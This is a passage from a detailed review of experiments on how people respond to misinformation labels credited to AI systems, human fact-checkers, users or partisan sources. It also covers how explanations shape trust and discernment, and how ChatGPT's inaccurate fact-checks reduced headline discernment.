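| Liberals, posts by liberals | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

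Every drop in belief except the 0.17 was statistically significant. Among liberals, the drop did not differ significantly by label type. When conservatives saw a post from a conservative, the algorithm's label lowered belief more than the users' label did (p = 0.019). The algorithm and fact-checker labels did not differ significantly in any of the four rows.

The algorithm also didn't reduce conservatives' partisan resistance compared with fact-checkers. Its label lowered conservatives' belief in conservative posts by 0.29 points less than in liberal posts, and the gap for fact-checkers was 0.28. The algorithm's label lowered conservatives' belief in both kinds of post slightly more than the fact-checkers' label did, but that difference could be due to chance. Liberals didn't show this resistance. Every label lowered their belief in liberal posts at least as much as in conservative ones.

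Participants' opinions of the labels fit the hypothesis better. They rated how far they agreed that their label was "politically unbiased", again on a seven-point scale. Both conservatives and liberals rated fact-checkers as less neutral when they corrected the participant's own side. Conservatives gave them an average of 3.49 for labels on liberal posts and 3.20 for labels on conservative ones, while liberals gave them 5.20 for labels on conservative posts and 4.99 for labels on liberal ones. Ratings of the algorithm did not show this pattern. Conservatives rated it almost the same in both cases (3.73 and 3.76), and liberals rated it higher when it corrected liberals (5.28) than when it corrected conservatives (4.92). Conservatives therefore found the algorithm less biased than fact-checkers, but not neutral, since both of their averages for it were below the midpoint of 4.

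An algorithm can therefore seem more impartial than fact-checkers without being more persuasive. It may even have done less to discourage sharing. Only the fact-checkers' label reliably lowered conservatives' intention to share posts by conservatives, by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. The algorithm's label lowered it by 0.22 points, but that change could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two labels. The algorithm was also not presented as purely automated, because participants who hovered over its label saw an explanation that the platform had developed it with third-party fact-checkers.

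Chae and Tewksbury also found that people can see a fact-check as less biased without being more persuaded by it. In some conditions of their three experiments, Republicans saw less political bias in a fact-check when they knew that AI was involved. The fact-checks still improved discernment among participants who had no favourable view of AI beforehand, but Chae and Tewksbury do not report that this effect grew. Neither human nor AI fact-checks changed how people felt about the politicians concerned or how competent they thought them.

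Other research more directly contradicts the idea that conservatives prefer AI fact-checks because they distrust human checkers. Guohou Shan and colleagues ran experiments in the United States and Britain with 370 social media users, who saw posts on divisive subjects such as immigration and vaccines that had been checked by an AI system, a human fact-checker or nobody. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026), AI labels lowered belief in false news more than human labels did, but mainly among progressives, while conservatives responded about equally to both and paid more attention to the news source's reputation. The earlier dissertation version, Shan's *Online Misinformation and Fact-Checking* (2024), found the same advantage among progressives for engagement. Jason Thatcher, a co-author, suggests that conservatives trust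 people because they are predictable and familiar, whereas progressives may trust technology.

Horne's finding that AI warnings worked best among people with little trust in news organisations need not conflict with this. Conservatives are more likely to distrust the news, but distrust and conservatism are different traits, so an experiment that sorts participants by party could miss an effect that depends on distrust.

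Newer experiments with language models suggest that partisan bias is smaller with AI but doesn't disappear. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) asked 1,000 people to rate 21 political headlines each. Some participants saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline's credibility, and others saw a media-bias rating from Ground News. People discounted the Ground News ratings when a headline didn't match their politics, while ChatGPT's assessments had similar average effects across political groups. But ChatGPT assessed accuracy, whereas Ground News rated political leaning, which invites a partisan reaction. Responses to particular ChatGPT verdicts also varied with participants' politics. Liberals reacted most strongly when it rated a headline inaccurate, and conservatives changed their ratings less.

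Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, showed 682 Americans partisan misinformation followed by an AI verdict. Whether the false story suited participants' party still affected how they saw both the verdict and the AI. The study had no human fact-checker for comparison, so the AI source may have reduced this partisan bias, but it did not remove it.

### Republicans and false posts about Trump's statements

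In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, Hegemann (2025) measured what people did in a simulated feed instead of what they said they would do. In September 2025, Hegemann recruited 1,450 Republicans through Prolific and gave them a Facebook-like site where they could react to, repost or comment on posts. The posts came from fictional users who endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, so a label on a false post was likely to be unwelcome.

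In the full study, *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, each person saw 12 posts with false or misleading statements and five with true ones. Each false post was equally likely to carry a label from fact-checkers, a label from other users, a label from AI, or no label. True posts had a 40% chance of no label and a 20% chance of each kind of label. Hegemann also randomised the name, picture and apparent popularity attached to each post, so differences between labels could not come from some profiles being more appealing.

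The results went against Hegemann's preregistered prediction that AI labels would work less well than labels from fact-checkers or other users. The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of engaging with a false post. The main analysis left out 241 people who never engaged with anything, and the weighted analysis adjusted the remaining sample to resemble American Republicans in sex, age, ethnicity and education.

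| Named source | Main analysis | All participants | Weighted analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | −2.3 | −2.8 | −2.5 |
| Other users | −2.1 | −2.7 | −1.8 |
| Fact-checkers | −1.0 (not significant) | −1.5 | −0.9 (not significant) |
| Engagement with no label | 57.5% | 53.3% | 57.6% |

In the main analysis, AI labels lowered engagement by 1.3 points more than fact-checkers' labels did. The difference between the two was significant in all three analyses. The difference between users' and fact-checkers' labels was significant only in the main analysis, where users' labels lowered engagement more. The effects of AI labels and users' labels did not differ reliably.

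Hegemann's conclusion that fact-checkers' labels don't influence Republicans' engagement is too strong. The main estimate is a fall of 1.0 point with a standard error of 0.5, which is borderline significant and compatible with anything from no effect to a fall of about two points. When Hegemann included all participants, the fall was 1.5 points and significant.

That wider analysis added 241 people who never engaged, which should have lowered the unlabelled rate from 57.5% to about 48% and made each label's effect about a sixth smaller. But the rate was 53.3% and the effects grew. The two analyses probably differ in some other way too, so the significant result for fact-checkers should be treated with some caution.

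All the effects are small. AI labels on all 12 false posts would prevent about one engagement for every four participants (0.28 per participant), and fact-checkers' labels would prevent about one for every eight. The AI labels reduced engagement by 4%, while Martel and Rand found that fact-checkers' warnings reduced sharing intention by 24.6%. However, the measures differ. Hegemann counted every reaction and comment as engagement, including critical ones, and a label may provoke critical comments while it discourages supportive ones.

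Unlike Horne and Yaqub's team, Hegemann also put labels on true posts, which makes it possible to calculate discernment for engagement. The regression for labels of any kind is, in percentage points:

engagement = 57.5 + 1.5 × true − 1.8 × labelled + 2.9 × (true × labelled)

"True" equals 1 for a true post and 0 for a false one, and "labelled" works the same way. This gives four average rates.

| | True posts | False posts | Gap |
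|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 59.0% | 57.5% | 1.5 points |
| Any label | 60.1% | 55.7% | 4.4 points |

Without labels, these Republicans engaged with true and false posts almost equally. Labels increased the gap between true and false posts by 2.9 points, of which 1.8 came from lower engagement with false posts and 1.1 from higher engagement with true ones. The increase for true posts was not significant by itself. This calculation combines all three sources, so it doesn't show whether AI labels improved discernment more than fact-checkers' labels did.

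The experiment also does not show that AI weakens partisan resistance in particular. All the participants were Republicans and all the posts supported Trump, so the experiment could not compare these corrections with corrections of false claims that participants would have welcomed. AI labels might have had the same advantage among Democrats, or on posts attacking Trump. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers and other users, but did not test this explanation.

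The users' labels performed well, which agrees with Chung and colleagues' result for crowdsourcing. In Jia and colleagues' study, however, users' labels barely affected conservatives' belief in conservative posts. Familiarity with Community Notes may explain some of the difference. Twitter's user-written notes were a new pilot when Jia's team began, and Republicans had probably had much more experience of such notes by September 2025. The explanation of the label in Jia's study also mentioned "designated users", and conservatives might have suspected that the platform chose them.

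### The reversal since 2020

Yaqub's team found in 2020 that an AI label made Republicans more willing to share false and satirical headlines. NYU Tandon reports the results by party, as the change in the number of such headlines people intended to share.

| Named source | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | −61% | −40% | −19% |
| News media | −36% | −29% | −4.5% |
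| Public | −37% | −17% | −6.7% |
| AI | −40% | −16% | +8.1% |

The increase among Republicans surprised the researchers, one of whom, Sameer Patil, suggested that conservatives may prefer more traditional ways of flagging false news. The increase could also be due to chance. Bikoff (2020) mentions a control group as well as the four label groups, so about 1,500 participants were split five ways. If a third of them were Republicans, the 8.1% comes from comparing two groups of about 100 people, and a difference of that size can easily arise even if the label has no effect.

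AI was the worst source for Republicans in this earlier study and the best in Hegemann's, largely because fact-checkers did so poorly in 2025. Their effect differed more between the studies than AI's did. Relative to engagement without labels, the reduction under fact-checkers went from 19% to less than 2%, while AI went from an 8.1% rise to a 4% fall.

Hegemann points out that generative AI has become part of everyday life since 2020, so Republicans may now find an AI label less strange. They may also have become more hostile to fact-checkers, whom politicians and platform owners have repeatedly accused of bias. Meta, for instance, cited concerns about fact-checkers' political bias when it announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking programme.

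But the designs also differ enough to produce a reversal by themselves. Yaqub's participants said whether they would share headlines, including satirical ones, whereas Hegemann's could react to, repost or comment on posts in a feed. Yaqub's team compared separate groups, while Hegemann's participants saw labels from every source mixed together and could compare them. All of Hegemann's false posts endorsed Trump, and fact-checkers may be especially unconvincing to Republicans when they correct him. The difference between the two results therefore has at least three parts:

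difference between results = change over time + effect of the different designs + chance

Two studies give only the total, which any combination of the three could produce. Researchers would have to repeat one of the designs with new participants to isolate the change over time.

Jia and colleagues' experiment makes it less likely that Republicans' response to AI labels simply changed over time. It began only a year after Yaqub's results appeared and well before ChatGPT, yet conservatives already believed false posts less when an algorithm had flagged them. They were also slightly less willing to share conservatives' posts, though this difference was not reliable. The increase in sharing intentions in Yaqub's 2020 study may therefore have reflected its label or headlines, or chance, more than a general hostility to AI among Republicans at the time.

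### Fact-checkers who openly take sides

If people reject fact-checks because they think the fact-checker is biased, a fact-checker that openly supports the other party should have little effect. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) tested this in April 2024 with 110 liberals and 106 conservatives in the United States. Some participants saw warnings from a "Blue Fact-Checker", which the researchers described as leaning liberal and often labelling conservative politicians' statements as false. Others saw warnings from a "Red Fact-Checker" with the opposite leaning, and the rest saw no warnings.

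Participants had to identify which party their fact-checker favoured before they could continue. They then rated the accuracy of six real and six false headlines on a seven-point scale. The false headlines carried a warning and a short correction, worded the same whichever fact-checker the label named.

The warnings lowered ratings of false headlines even when the fact-checker opposed the participant's politics. Without warnings, people rated false headlines that suited their own side 4.24 on average. The average fell to 2.64 when the fact-checker shared their politics and to 2.81 when it did not, a difference that was not reliable. The opposing fact-checker's warnings thus had about 90% of the effect of the like-minded one's. Conservatives, who the hypothesis predicts will be the most resistant, lowered their ratings of pro-conservative false headlines from 4.71 to 3.19 when the liberal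 fact-checker flagged them, and to 2.87 when the conservative one did. There was no sign of a backfire effect, and neither fact-checker reliably changed ratings of real headlines.

A fact-checker that corrects its own side may persuade the opposing side more than that side's own fact-checker does. The liberal fact-checker lowered conservatives' belief in false pro-liberal headlines from 2.45 to 1.73, while the conservative fact-checker had no reliable effect on that belief. Lee and colleagues suggest that a source seems more objective when it admits something against its own interest.

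These results suggest that an AI source could gain little by seeming neutral. Conservatives' ratings of false headlines from their own side differed by only 0.32 points between the friendly and the opposing fact-checker, while warnings from the opposing one lowered those ratings by 1.52 points. The estimate is rough because each of these groups contained fewer than 40 conservatives. The corrections also gave participants evidence to judge, so a brief flag without evidence might leave more room for suspicion.

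Martel and Rand's finding that warnings work on people who distrust fact-checkers supports the same conclusion. Similarly, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) found in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* that chatbots changed people's trust in headlines even when the chatbot leaned against their politics. But AI fact-checkers may not keep a reputation for neutrality. The paper cites preliminary evidence that Republicans on X tend to choose Grok over Perplexity to check claims.

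## Experiments on explaining why a post was flagged

A label that gives a reason lets readers judge the reason as well as the label's source. This might help AI-generated labels in particular, since few readers know how an AI system classifies a post.

### Kinds of explanation

Researchers have tried very different explanations. The table shows four invented labels for the false claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The claim and the evidence against it come from the materials in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026).

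| Kind of explanation | Example label |
|---|---|
| None (a bare verdict) | "False, according to an AI fact-checker." |
| Contradicting evidence | "False. On a good site, a windmill can repay that energy within three years." |
| Suspicious features | "False. The post makes a sweeping claim ('never') and names no source." |
| How the system works | "False. Our AI system combines ratings from ordinary users with machine learning." |

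An explanation that cites contradicting evidence addresses the claim itself, so readers can weigh the evidence even if they distrust whoever wrote the label. An explanation that lists suspicious features describes how the post looks or reads, and true posts can have those features too. A description of how the labeling system works is easy to add because it is the same on every post, but it gives readers no reason to doubt a particular post.

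An explanation can affect how much people trust the label, how well they understand how the system reached its verdict, and how well they tell true posts from false ones. These outcomes may not change in the same direction. Showing people that the system uses a crude method should improve their understanding but lower their trust. A persuasive explanation can raise trust even when the verdict is wrong.

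### Effects on judgement

*Trust It or Not* (Seo, Xiong and Lee, 2019) compared human and machine-learning labels in two online experiments with 552 and 624 Americans. Participants first judged eight political headlines, half of them false. Except in a control group, every false headline carried a label and none of the true ones did. The researchers wrote the labels themselves, and no real algorithm checked the headlines.

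They measured judgement partly with d′ ("d prime"), a form of discernment from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of false headlines judged false) − z(share of true headlines judged false)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Someone who judges 75% of false headlines and 25% of true ones to be false has a d′ of about 1.35. If they judged both kinds false equally often, their d′ would be 0, regardless of how suspicious they were in general.

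| Label on false headlines | False headlines judged correctly | True headlines judged correctly | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Experiment 1* | | | |
| None | 72.6% | 39.7% | 1.17 |
| "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact.com" | 79.2% | 45.1% | 1.37 |
| "Disputed by a Machine Learning Algorithm" | 71.7% | 38.4% | 1.12 |
| The same, "with 97% Accuracy" | 74.5% | 39.7% | 1.34 |
| *Experiment 2* | | | |
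| None | 70.1% | 44.8% | 1.20 |
| Fact-checkers | 73.9% | 42.5% | 1.33 |
| Machine learning | 73.8% | 39.8% | 1.26 |
| Machine learning with a bar chart | 78.3% | 43.0% | 1.41 |

In the first experiment, the plain machine-learning label made no reliable difference, while the fact-checkers' label raised the share of correct judgements across all headlines from 56% to 62%. In the second, the researchers removed the news outlet's name from every headline and added a bar chart to one of the machine-learning labels. The bars showed scores for the reliability of the source and the truthfulness of the content and the picture. The label with the chart had the highest d′ and was the only one that did reliably better than no label (p = 0.048). The fact-checkers' label no longer had a reliable effect.

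The researchers tested each label only against no label, so these results don't establish that the chart made the machine-learning label better than the human one. Judging from their statistics, two labels would have to differ by a little over 0.2 in d′ for the difference to be reliable. The label with the chart was 0.08 ahead of the fact-checkers' label and 0.15 ahead of the plain machine-learning label, so both leads could be due to chance. By the same rough calculation, the fact-checkers' lead of 0.25 over the plain machine-learning label in the first experiment was probably reliable, but it shrank to 0.07 in the second.

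The chart may also have helped for reasons unrelated to explaining the algorithm. In the first experiment, 59% of participants said the news outlet most influenced their judgements of accuracy. The second experiment hid the outlet, but the chart's bar for source reliability restored some of that information. The benefit was brief, as none of the labels improved judgements of unlabelled headlines later in the session or a week afterwards.

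In a larger study, *Reliability Matters*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared AI warnings with and without a chart in three experiments on COVID-19 news with 2,692 Americans. The chart scored each false story from 1 to 5 on its content, its source and other users' comments. In the first experiment, blue bars showed how credible the story was on each of these. They lowered belief in true stories, which had no chart, but did not reliably lower belief in false ones. The second experiment added a version with red bars that showed how false the story was. The table gives the second experiment's average accuracy ratings on a seven-point scale.

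| Label on false stories | True stories | False stories | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 5.48 | 3.17 | 2.31 |
| Warning and blue credibility chart | 5.41 | 3.22 | 2.19 |
| Warning and red falsity chart | 5.33 | 2.89 | 2.44 |

The red chart lowered belief in false stories, but the differences in discernment were small enough to be due to chance. Every chart had low scores on two of its three bars, so the blue version showed a story with mostly low credibility and the red version showed one with mostly low falsity. Based on these scores, the red version should have lowered belief less than the blue one, but participants believed the story less when they saw the red version. The colour and the word "false" probably influenced them more than the reasons did.

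Explaining in general terms how a labelling system works may slightly improve people's judgement. Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021), in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, asked 1,473 Americans how likely they would be to share 20 headlines, half of them false. Two groups first read about a system that combined ratings from ordinary people with machine learning. One then saw plain labels on the false headlines, and the other saw labels that also explained how the system had produced them. A third group saw no labels. The system was imaginary, and it flagged every false headline and no true ones.

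Without labels, participants rated their willingness to share true headlines 0.267 points higher than their willingness to share false ones, on a six-point scale. Plain labels widened this gap by 0.135 points, and labels with an explanation widened it by 0.217. Both improvements over no label were reliable, but the extra 0.082 points from the explanation were not. The estimated probability that the explanation added nothing or did harm was 11%, so a small benefit is likely but not established.

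That benefit may have come from the headlines without labels. Such statistical models usually code false headlines as 0 and true ones as 1. If this one did, both kinds of label lowered willingness to share false headlines by about 0.16 points, and nearly all of the explanation's extra effect came from greater willingness to share true headlines. People who understand how a system works may be more likely to take the absence of a warning as a sign that a headline is true, which helps only if the system rarely misses false ones.

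The comparison is also less reliable because participants in the plain-label group were more likely to recall seeing a label with an explanation than one without. They may have been thinking of what they had read about the system beforehand.

Explanations of particular claims have not clearly done better than a plain warning either. Hsu, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Is Explanation the Cure?*, had GPT-4 use evidence from PolitiFact to write a sentence for each false claim, stating what change would make the claim correct. They checked the sentences for errors. The 215 American participants rated eight claims before seeing any label, again soon after seeing one, and again a day or two later. The table shows the percentage of correct ratings at each stage.

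| Label on false claims | False claims: before, after, later | True claims: before, after, later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 38, 38 | 35, 37, 34 |
| Stop sign with a plain warning | 40, 72, 66 | 33, 52, 49 |
| Stop sign with GPT-4's explanation | 41, 77, 69 | 35, 44, 40 |

On false claims, the explanation did slightly better than the plain warning, but the difference could easily be due to chance. On true claims, which had no labels, the plain warning group improved more. Across true and false claims, an average of 62% of ratings were correct soon after the plain warning and about 61% soon after the explanation. Hsu and colleagues suspect that the red stop sign, which appeared on both labels, drew attention away from the text. If so, the experiment only partly tested the effect of the explanation.

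### Reasons that encourage sharing

A badly chosen reason can make a warning less effective. Lim and Perrault (2024), in *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels*, showed political posts in a simulated feed to 200 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Participants could like, comment on or share each post. In the first phase, two of four false posts carried the label "This post may be false". In the second, an automated fact-checker gave its main reason for flagging a post. The table shows how often participants chose each action for false posts.

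| Label | Like | Comment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 25% | 3.8% |
| "This post may be false" | 8.0% | 20% | 2.5% |
| Similar posts reported as false | 8.0% | 20% | 4.3% |
| Other posts by the account reported as false | 6.2% | 21% | 4.5% |
| Post spreading widely and very quickly | 8.5% | 21% | 7.5% |

The generic warning reduced intended comments (p = 0.032) and had no effect on likes. According to the abstract, it also reduced sharing, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.077). Each participant saw two posts of each kind, so the percentages amount to about 15 shares of 400 unlabelled posts and 10 shares of 400 labelled ones.

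Adding reasons changed sharing but did not reliably change likes or comments. Participants shared posts labelled as "spreading quickly" three times as often as posts with the generic warning, and reliably more often than posts with either of the other two reasons. The increase was largest for posts that suited their own party, which they shared 11% of the time. Lim and Perrault suggest that people took rapid spread as a sign of breaking news or popularity. The "spreading quickly" label was also the only one of the four without the word "false".

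The comparison between generic and explained warnings is less reliable, because the generic warning always came first and the second phase also included true posts. These problems don't affect the comparison among the three reasons, which all appeared in the same phase. Speed of spread may be a useful clue for an algorithm, but readers can interpret it differently.

The same two researchers had earlier compared a wider range of explanations in *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (2023). Their 180 participants saw an automated verdict of "true" or "false" on 12 headlines. Five groups also saw an explanation, either one of three charts showing how much each word counted towards the verdict, a set of social media comments, or evidence from other news articles. The explanations had limited effects on whether people agreed with the verdict or would share the news, although people's judgements became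 more alike. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate effects.

### Effects on trust and understanding

Explanations have not generally made people trust AI labels more. In the second of the 2019 experiments, 30.6% of people who saw the fact-checkers' label trusted it "a lot" or "a great deal", compared with 11.9% for the machine-learning label with the chart and 7.5% for the plain machine-learning label. Few people trusted the label with the chart, even though it had the highest d′.

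In all three of the 2024 experiments, people trusted the AI system less when its warning came with a chart. In the first, average trust fell from 5.51 to 5.23 on a seven-point scale. In the second, it was 5.49 with the warning alone, 5.18 with the red chart and 4.98 with the blue one. Seo and colleagues suggest that participants applied the chart's factors to unlabelled stories and concluded that the system had missed some false ones. The lower trust may have been reasonable anyway, because the researchers rotated the scores among the stories instead of calculating them for each one, so a chart could clash with what readers saw.

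Telling people how reliable the system was had a much larger effect. In the third experiment, participants read that the system would probably make many mistakes in one phase and few in the other. Trust averaged 4.52 for the unreliable system and 5.21 for the reliable one. Belief in true stories rose from 5.35 to 5.68, while average belief in false stories hardly changed. Being told the system was reliable seems mainly to have made people more reassured when a story had no warning.

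Epstein's team found no reliable difference in trust between plain and explained labels. The explanation was meant to help people understand how the labelling worked, but those who saw it did not report a reliably better understanding. They were only slightly more likely to say that the label gave them new information (p = 0.067).

Citing evidence may help users understand a label more than describing how the post was flagged. Liao and colleagues compared labels that cited contradicting information, labels that pointed out suspicious wording, and labels with no explanation. Users understood the first kind better than the second. Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* adds that users preferred some explanation to none.

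People also use evidence when they can see it easily. Warren and colleagues gave 208 people AI verdicts on eight claims, with two evidence documents that opened in the same window. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty; the rest saw only the verdict and a certainty score. People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the verdict and score alone (3.88 and 3.80 versus 3.32 on a five-point scale). But the explanations did not reliably change how much people trusted the system or how often they accepted its verdict.

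This is probably because everyone could read the evidence. Participants said they had used it in 68% of their decisions, more than any other information. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them, so some people seem to have read the explanation instead of the evidence. However, participants had up to five minutes per claim. In earlier studies that offered links to sources, people followed them only 10% to 28% of the time, and people scrolling through a feed have even less reason to stop and read the evidence.

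### How two stereotypes can produce equal trust

People trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally in the experiment by Liao and colleagues. Each of the 291 participants saw labels from either an AI or a human fact-checker, with one of the three kinds of explanation, on posts in a simulated feed. The researchers argue that the equal trust resulted from two stereotypes pulling in opposite directions. The positive stereotype (objectivity) went with higher trust, and the negative one (a lack of human judgement) went with lower trust. In simplified form:

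AI's lead in trust = (rise in positive stereotype × its effect on trust) − (rise in negative stereotype × its effect on trust)

Suppose an AI label raises belief in the fact-checker's objectivity by 0.8 points, and each of those points adds 0.5 to trust. That is a gain of 0.4. Suppose the label also raises the belief that the fact-checker lacks human judgement by 1 point, which takes 0.4 off trust. The gain and the loss cancel out, and average trust is the same as for a human label. (These numbers are invented.)

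If this is right, readers can trust AI and human labels equally and still take the source into account, and a small change in the label or the task could lead them to trust one more than the other. That might help explain why comparisons of AI and human labels have produced mixed results. According to Penn State, people tended to trust AI more for scanning posts for warning signs and humans more for piecing evidence together.

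Citing evidence made labels easier to understand than pointing out suspicious features, but it also made readers more likely to think that an algorithm lacks human judgement. This is a problem for designers of AI labels, because the more informative explanation draws attention to a task readers think machines do badly. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, thinks readers underrate AI, which can sift evidence from many sources more efficiently than people can.

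The evidence for the mechanism is indirect. The researchers assigned sources and explanations at random, but they could only measure the stereotypes, so people who already trusted a label for another reason may have been more willing to call the algorithm objective.

Other tests of the machine heuristic give it mixed support. *Can professional or AI fact checking protect trust in journalism* (2026) reports an experiment with 526 people on fact-checks of a political influencer's post. Crediting the fact-check to AI made it no more effective than crediting it to a human, even among people who strongly believed that machines are objective. These people should have preferred AI if the positive stereotype were driving responses. Disclosing how the fact-checking worked narrowed the partisan gap in how credible people found the fact-checker.

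Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agency in Fact-Checking*, found some support for the heuristic among people inclined to believe in conspiracies. Their 506 participants saw news about conspiracy theories that named either an AI or a human as the fact-checker. For people with a strong conspiratorial outlook, an AI fact-checker could trigger the positive stereotype, which was associated with a greater intention to take corrective action. The researchers suggest that such people are suspicious of humans in particular. This resembles Horne's result for people who distrust news organisations, but it depends on the same kind of indirect link between stereotype and response.

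### Whether explanations close the gap with human labels

The claim that explanation makes AI labels as good as human ones can mean two things. An AI label with an explanation might match a human label without one, as Seo's team found in 2019 for judgement but not for trust. That comparison favours the AI label, because human fact-checkers can explain themselves too. The stricter test is whether an explanation helps AI labels more than it helps human ones, and it needs four groups:

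gap closed = (AI explained − AI bare) − (human explained − human bare)

If explanations improve AI labels more than human ones, they help AI labels catch up. The 2024 experiments by Seo and colleagues, and those by Epstein's and Hsu's teams, had no human labels for comparison, so they measured at most the effect of adding explanations to AI labels. Liao and colleagues tested both AI and human labels with and without explanations, but they split their 291 participants among six combinations of source and explanation, with about 49 people in each.

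By standard formulas, a comparison of two groups of n people has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold only if that difference is at least about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations. For the gap closed, which combines four groups, the minimum is about 2.8 × √(4/n) standard deviations.

| Comparison | People per group | Smallest difference likely to show up |
|---|---|---|
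| AI and human labels, all explanations combined | about 146 | 0.33 |
| Evidence and no explanation, both sources combined | 97 | 0.40 |
| AI and human labels, with evidence only | about 49 | 0.57 |
| Gap closed by adding evidence | about 49 | 0.80 |

The experiment could therefore detect a moderate overall difference in trust between AI and human labels. Even if the two labels' average ratings in the experiment were identical, the true difference could be up to about 0.23 standard deviations in either direction. Among Horne's participants with little trust in the news, AI warnings outperformed fact-checkers' warnings by about 0.26 standard deviations. An experiment of this size would miss a difference that large about four times in ten.

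The study is much less able to detect whether explanations narrow the gap between AI and human labels. An explanation would have to help AI labels by 0.8 standard deviations more than human ones for the study to detect the difference, and that is larger than any warning effect in Horne's study. Detecting an extra benefit of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 780 people in each of the four groups, or more than 3,000 in all. Participants would also need to judge both true and false posts, because Liao's main outcome was trust, and the 2019 experiments show that people may not judge posts best when they see the label they trust most.

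## Experiments with accurate and mistaken AI verdicts

When every label in an attribution experiment is correct, the experiment measures only how willing people are to follow a label. A real AI fact-checker makes mistakes, and people may follow its incorrect labels too.

Suppose that a verdict of "false" lowers belief by 10 points, whether or not it is correct. If the labels are perfect, belief in false posts falls by 10 points, belief in true posts stays the same, and discernment rises by 10. If the system instead catches only 80% of false posts and wrongly flags 20% of true ones, average belief falls by 8 points for false posts and 2 for true ones, so discernment rises by only 6. The gain is 40% smaller, even though people respond to each label in the same way. An experiment with real AI output measures the combined effect of the system's accuracy and people's response to its labels, so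 researchers have to analyze correct and mistaken verdicts separately to distinguish the two.

### ChatGPT's fact-checks and human ones

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested real ChatGPT fact-checks on 2,159 Americans, in a sample that matched the population in age, gender, race, education and party. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines. Half were true and half were false, and half of each kind favoured each party. One group answered yes or no to whether they believed each headline. A separate group said whether they would share it. Each group had four conditions:

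- no fact-check
- ChatGPT's fact-check below every headline
- a button that revealed ChatGPT's fact-check
- a human-written fact-check below every headline

The ChatGPT answers came from a version of GPT-3.5 in January 2023. The researchers asked ChatGPT whether each headline was likely to be true and classed its answers as "true", "false" or "unsure".

| | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
|---|---|---|---|
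| 20 true headlines | 3 (15%) | 13 (65%) | 4 (20%) |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 (10%) | 18 (90%) |

ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines but only 15% of the true ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the belief data, counts "unsure" as wrong and puts the model's overall accuracy at 52%, about the same as tossing a coin. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that the model may have had less information about the true headlines because they were more recent. Prompts that allowed only "true" or "false" as answers did not raise its overall accuracy.

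At these error rates, if 100 of 1,000 posts in a feed were false, ChatGPT would put warnings on 90 of them and on 180 true posts, so two-thirds of its warnings would be mistaken.

The table shows how each kind of fact-check changed discernment compared with no fact-check, in percentage points.

| Fact-check | Belief | Sharing intention |
|---|---|---|
| Human, always shown | +18.1 | +9.0 |
| ChatGPT, always shown | −4.5 (not significant) | −0.4 (not significant) |
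| ChatGPT, shown on request | −0.3 (not significant) | −0.7 (not significant) |

DeVerna's team had predicted that ChatGPT's fact-checks would help. When participants always saw the fact-checks, the 95% confidence interval for belief ran from a loss of 10.0 points to a gain of 0.9, so the experiment almost rules out a sizeable benefit.

### How the net effect adds up

The overall effect of an AI fact-checker on belief depends on how often it gives each verdict and on what each verdict does to belief:

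net effect = sum of (share of headlines that get a verdict × effect of that verdict on belief)

True and false headlines need separate calculations. The effects below come from DeVerna's regression, which adjusts for age and education. They compare people who always saw ChatGPT's fact-checks with people who saw none.

| Headline and verdict | Share | Effect on belief (points) | Share × effect |
|---|---|---|---|
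| True, called true | 0.15 | +4.8 | +0.72 |
| True, unsure | 0.65 | +1.2 | +0.78 |
| True, called false | 0.20 | −12.0 | −2.40 |
| All true headlines | 1.00 | | −0.90 |
| False, called false | 0.90 | +2.9 | +2.61 |
| False, unsure | 0.10 | +9.8 | +0.98 |
| All false headlines | 1.00 | | +3.59 |

Discernment therefore changes by −0.90 − 3.59 = −4.49 points. This matches the fall of 4.5 points that DeVerna's team measured directly.

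The AI system did the most harm when it labeled true headlines "false", which lowered belief in them by 12 points. This is the tainted truth effect. The system mislabeled only four headlines this way, but they account for more than half of the net loss.

An "unsure" verdict on a false headline raised belief by almost 10 points. ChatGPT's uncertain answers often began with "It is possible that", which readers may have taken as mild support. But only two false headlines got this verdict, so the effect may have come more from those two stories than from the uncertainty. On true headlines, "unsure" made almost no difference.

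Correct verdicts contributed most to the loss. People believed false headlines slightly more often when ChatGPT had rightly called them false. The rise was significant in the regression but not in the simpler comparison of group averages, so DeVerna's team left it out of their main results. Even if the rise was due to chance, there is no sign that the correct verdicts lowered belief, which they should have done. Human fact-checks didn't do much better, lowering belief in false headlines by only about 2.4 points. Something about the headlines or the setting may have made belief in the false ones hard to change, whoever wrote the check.

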